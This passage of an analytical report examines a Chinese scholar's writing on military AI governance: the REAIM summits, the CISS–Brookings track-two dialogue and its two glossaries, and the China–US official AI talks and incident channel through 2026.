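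The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a dedicated forum for non-binding rules. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, with more than 2,000 participants from 100 countries. Zhu and Su concluded from it that rule-making was moving from limits on weapons towards standards of conduct. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had made much the same point in her closing speech, saying that traditional arms control dealt with capabilities, while newer discussions tried to separate responsible from irresponsible behaviour.

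Zhu and Su suggest three motives. Nobody has defined the technology well enough to limit it, the leading powers may want to secure their advantage before accepting limits, and whoever sets the terms of "responsible AI" gains influence over later rules. Only the first motive is not self-interested, and it is unclear from speeches at a summit which mattered most. The summit is also weak evidence for a general shift, because its subject was responsible use from the start. At the CCW, more than 100 states were still pressing for a new law on the weapons in 2026.

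The report's more political claim is that Western-led bodies push China to the margins. Zhu and Su examine the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and of the G20, as well as the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed. They place the G7 countries, Australia and India at the centre of this network, with China and Russia taking part only through the G20. They also quote Michael Kratsios, a White House official, who presented the OECD principles as a statement of values shared by like-minded democracies.

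China does have less say in these bodies, but some of the evidence counts against the idea of an American plan. According to the report itself, Washington first resisted the Global Partnership because it feared excessive regulation and duplication of the OECD's work. The G20 is also a weak example. The report treats the G20 principles as a vehicle for American values, but in the August 2022 commentary Zhu and Chen had listed them among the international efforts that China had actively helped to shape.

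The Hague summit is the clearest counterexample. Zhu and Su write that more than 60 countries endorsed its call to action, but they don't mention that China was one of them. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, another rival of the West, but China took part. China may have had little influence on the text it endorsed, but omitting its endorsement makes the country look more isolated than it was.

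China has since moved away from the process. It attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed the "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. Neither China nor the United States signed, so by then REAIM was hardly a tool of American policy. The decline in signatures also suggests that rules of conduct are not much easier to agree on than limits on weapons once the strongest states lose interest.

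### Public commentary

Zhu made a similar complaint about exclusion in the press in the autumn of 2023, though about AI and the internet in general. In his October article on the Internet Governance Forum, he warned that countries behind in new technology would struggle to have a say in the rules. He also condemned the "abuse of export controls", a common Chinese description of American limits on technology sales. In a November interview, he described the current pattern as "the strong go first and set the law", which leaves weaker countries to follow.

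His remedy in the interview was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October at its Belt and Road Forum. He said it would let developing countries take part in governing AI and share the results, and he called for help with infrastructure, training, joint research and market exchanges. His argument closely follows the government's and repeats its phrase about a community with a "shared future". It is also inconsistent with his objection to the G7's code of conduct, which was that only a few countries were drafting it, since a single government produced the Chinese initiative. The initiative promises wide consultation, which may answer the objection if other countries can change the text, but he did not discuss whether they can.

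The journal article is more guarded. In it, Zhu and colleagues describe the struggle over rules as part of the great powers' competitive strategy, most visibly between China and the United States. On that reading, China's initiative would also be part of the competition. The authors also start from the general laws of war, especially the duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, find that Chinese debate on military AI tends to replace universal ethics with frameworks based on sovereignty, so the journal article is closer to the international legal debate than much Chinese writing is. Near the end, however, Zhu and colleagues also use official language, appealing to the "community with a shared future" to solve the problem of verification.

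## The unofficial China–US dialogue on AI and his part in it

Zhu's fullest known account of the talks between CISS and Brookings is the essay he wrote with Xiao Qian in April 2024. The two governments were then preparing their first official meeting on AI, and the essay is partly an argument that the unofficial talks should continue alongside it.

### How the talks worked

Xiao and Zhu write that Fu Ying and John Allen started the project. They call Allen an admiral, but he was a Marine Corps general. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count the rounds from October 2019, but other CISS accounts give June 2019 as the starting date. The project may have launched in June and held its first meeting in October, but CISS does not explain the difference.

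The two think tanks agreed on the topics, format, participants and venue of each round. Xiao and Zhu write that the think tanks kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst, and held in-person meetings in third countries. Later records fit this account. One round in 2019 and two in each of the next five years would make 11, and CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) places the 12th in Munich on 13–14 February 2025. The two sides met in Munich again a year later, and CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

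Meeting in a third country is partly meant to protect the participants. In the *Foreign Policy* article *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She argued that they should not have to worry that an honest technical discussion would make later travel harder.

The first rounds were about weapons. Experts discussed how AI identifies targets, whether its use complies with international law, what data it learns from and how secure it is. They then turned to confidence-building measures, modest steps such as giving notice of a military exercise that make each side less likely to misread the other. Xiao and Zhu concede that progress was halting. Falling trust, military confrontation and technological rivalry left the participants unsure whether the two countries could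 agree on such measures.

The two teams also had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they invented scenarios involving lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle. Xiao and Zhu do not describe how these discussions went, except to say that experts from both countries stressed the role of people in managing a crisis.

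By 2026, something close to the last scenario had happened. According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), CNN reported in September that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. The US military believed the ship was carrying nuclear material and began preparing to board it. An officer then examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it.

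### The two glossaries

Xiao and Zhu report that a working group on terminology reached "consensus on 25 terms". This probably means the two sides agreed on which terms mattered and roughly what they covered, since they published separate definitions four months later. The Chinese glossary, titled *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* in English (CISS, 2024), has 26 numbered entries. The American one, which the Brookings Institution (2024) published on 30 August, began with almost the same 26 headings in the same order. Each team wrote its own definitions to show the other exactly what it meant by each term.

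The Chinese and American entries on "meaningful human control" give reasonable but very different definitions. The Chinese experts point out that scholars invented the phrase and that it is not an official military term. They take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. The American experts require that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the action is lawful, and that the weapon's testing and the operators' training allow effective control.

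An officer might approve each strike on a screen, with a few seconds for each and no way to check the software's reasoning. That would seem to satisfy the Chinese definition, since a person confirms every attack, but probably not the American one. The American definition could allow a well-trained officer who knows that an area contains only enemy tanks to send in a tested weapon that chooses among them by itself. The Chinese definition apparently would not, because nobody confirms the individual strikes. The ship incident involved a boarding and not a weapon, but it shows why the American condition about information matters, because a human could have confirmed the operation without asking where the intelligence came from.

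The Chinese definition is therefore the stricter of the two on one point, which is surprising given how little the Chinese government would ban. The definition is compatible with the government's position because the experts were explaining a phrase, not proposing a law.

Xiao and Zhu say that the two sides continued to differ over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Judging by the glossaries, this may be because the American experts' definitions leave little difference between the two. They use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that selects and engages its own targets, even if a supervisor can override it. Their definition of intelligence comes from an engineering framework for unmanned systems and depends on how well a machine can operate autonomously in a given setting.

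The Chinese experts define intelligent weapons by their equipment, such as AI and sensors, which gives the weapons some ability to make decisions and to find and attack targets. For autonomous weapons, they quote a 2022 government paper that explains what autonomy is for and separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, but does not define what makes a weapon autonomous.

The distinction between autonomy and intelligence would matter in any agreement. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles according to fixed rules is autonomous but not very intelligent, while a language model that recommends targets to a commander is more intelligent but less autonomous. Limits on "autonomous weapons" could cover the gun and miss the language model. Xiao and Zhu suggest that experts develop a scale for both qualities and use public information to rate existing weapons on it.

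Parallel definitions can keep a negotiator from mistaking a difference in vocabulary for a difference in policy, or the reverse. They commit neither government to anything. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official and that government policy would override them. The Chinese group included two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its members knew how the Chinese military uses these words, but they did not write on the military's behalf.

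The work later moved from weapons to wider risks. The two sides proposed 20 more terms for the Munich round in February 2025, and each defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine in March and another term in January 2026. The new American entries include "existential risk", which the experts define as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's people or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Philosophers usually reserve the phrase for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, so a Chinese expert who knew only that meaning would think the Americans meant something much rarer.

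### Zhu's part in the talks

Zhu's known contribution is his writing. In 2021 he reported some of the participants' views and proposed a joint glossary, and in 2024 he described the project at greater length. The glossary may not have been his idea, since experts at the meetings had already compared definitions and he may have been passing on someone else's plan.

No known record of a CISS–Brookings meeting names him as a participant. This is only weak evidence that he did not attend, because the organisers publish few names. CISS's notice of the 12th round lists no participants, and Brookings thanks its own experts only as a group. For a forum with nearly 30 participants that CISS held in Beijing in January 2026, CISS (2026) names only the four people who chaired sessions.

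Zhu is not in the author lists for the 2024 glossary or the March 2026 collection by Lu and colleagues, which followed that year's meeting in Munich. He is also missing from the list for the June 2026 collection, in which CISS says its AI researchers drew on the talks with Brookings. Readers of the English glossary might confuse him with Zhu Qichao, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who helped write it.

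In the June 2026 collection, his co-author Xiao writes as a participant in the dialogue, saying that she has "personally observed" experts from both countries sharing similar concerns. Zhu's role is less clear. The 2024 essay is in the third person throughout, with "the two sides" and "experts" where a participant might have written "we". Zhu may have attended some rounds as a junior researcher or worked from colleagues' notes. His 2021 remark about how worried the soldiers and diplomats were fits either possibility.

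### The forecast and the official talks

Xiao and Zhu defend track-two talks mainly as a way to divide work between experts and officials. They argue that experts can keep communicating when official contact is difficult. When the governments do talk, experts can work on questions that are sensitive or slow to resolve, such as the meaning of key terms, the legal basis for cooperation and the rules that might preserve strategic stability. Xiao and Zhu expected the official meeting to deal with general AI governance more readily than with military AI. With an American presidential election also approaching, they thought talks specifically about military AI were unlikely.

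Their forecast proved right about two weeks after CISS posted the essay. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks and global governance of AI, according to CCTV News. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, lists the same two topics in the June 2026 collection and adds the vague phrase "issues of mutual concern". The forecast was cautious, however, since trust between the two militaries was low and neither government had shown much wish to discuss its weapons.

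The leaders went further than their officials, which was not foreseen in the essay. When Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. But this did not lead to regular talks. Xiao complained in August 2026 that the world's two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation about the technology.

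By then Trump and Xi had agreed, in Beijing in May 2026, to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade negotiations are an unlikely place to discuss weapons, so the setting also fits the forecast. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due in November.

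The White House announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the official texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than any human. The glossaries were supposed to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, though the cause here was an American political choice, not a lack of definitions.

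The plans for November again focused mostly on general safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks would cover AI agents that escape human control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

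The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. If Bessent's later account of the leaders' agreement on human involvement is accurate, they did discuss military AI. Xiao and Zhu's forecast has therefore held up well for meetings of officials and less well for summits, where leaders have twice made a short commitment on military AI without saying how to carry it out.

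The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its scope is uncertain. CCTV News reported that Kevin Rudd, head of the US-based Asia Society, understood it to be already working. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving a country's "models", which suggests a laboratory accident more than a clash between drones. If the channel does not cover military accidents, it leaves out the case that most worried Zhu in 2021.

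That would leave plenty of work for track two, but its agenda has also broadened. Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, writes in the June 2026 collection that China–US discussions of AI have expanded over the past two years from military uses to advanced models, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Officials are now taking up some of the same subjects. Xiao and Zhu saw the experts' special contribution as discussing the military questions that governments avoided. That contribution will shrink if the experts move away from those questions too.

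### Influence on governments

The main doubt about such talks is whether they change what governments do. Xiao and Zhu do not address this directly, but they describe how the think tanks invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept their governments informed of progress. CISS also does commissioned research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. Officials could therefore learn what the experts had discussed, but none of this shows that they acted on it.

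Qi Haotian of Peking University, who belonged to the glossary group, goes further in his June 2026 essay, writing that track-two talks have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. In the next sentence he calls for experts to break through bureaucratic barriers and get their findings into military decision-making, so he evidently thinks much of the work has not reached military decision-makers. Xiao similarly wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the obstacles to cooperation were more political than technical, and that government had the authority to act but much of the knowledge about advanced AI was outside it.

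The incident channel shows how hard it is to settle the matter. Qi's essay, published three months before the governments announced the channel, proposes one in detail. It would be used to find out whether a dangerous AI failure was real, local, faked or spreading, not to assign blame. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected and what that side had done to contain the damage. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the governments, but others had the same idea. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, said that people there had discussed something like the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments have also published none of the details that would link their channel to Qi's proposal. Better evidence would be an official who credited the talks, or a government text with wording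 that only the experts had used.

Influence can also run from governments to experts. The Chinese glossary takes its entry on autonomous weapons from a government paper, so an American who read the entry learned Beijing's position as well as the views of Chinese scholars. Learning that position is useful to a negotiator even if the talks never change a policy, and it is easier to demonstrate than the impact Qi describes.
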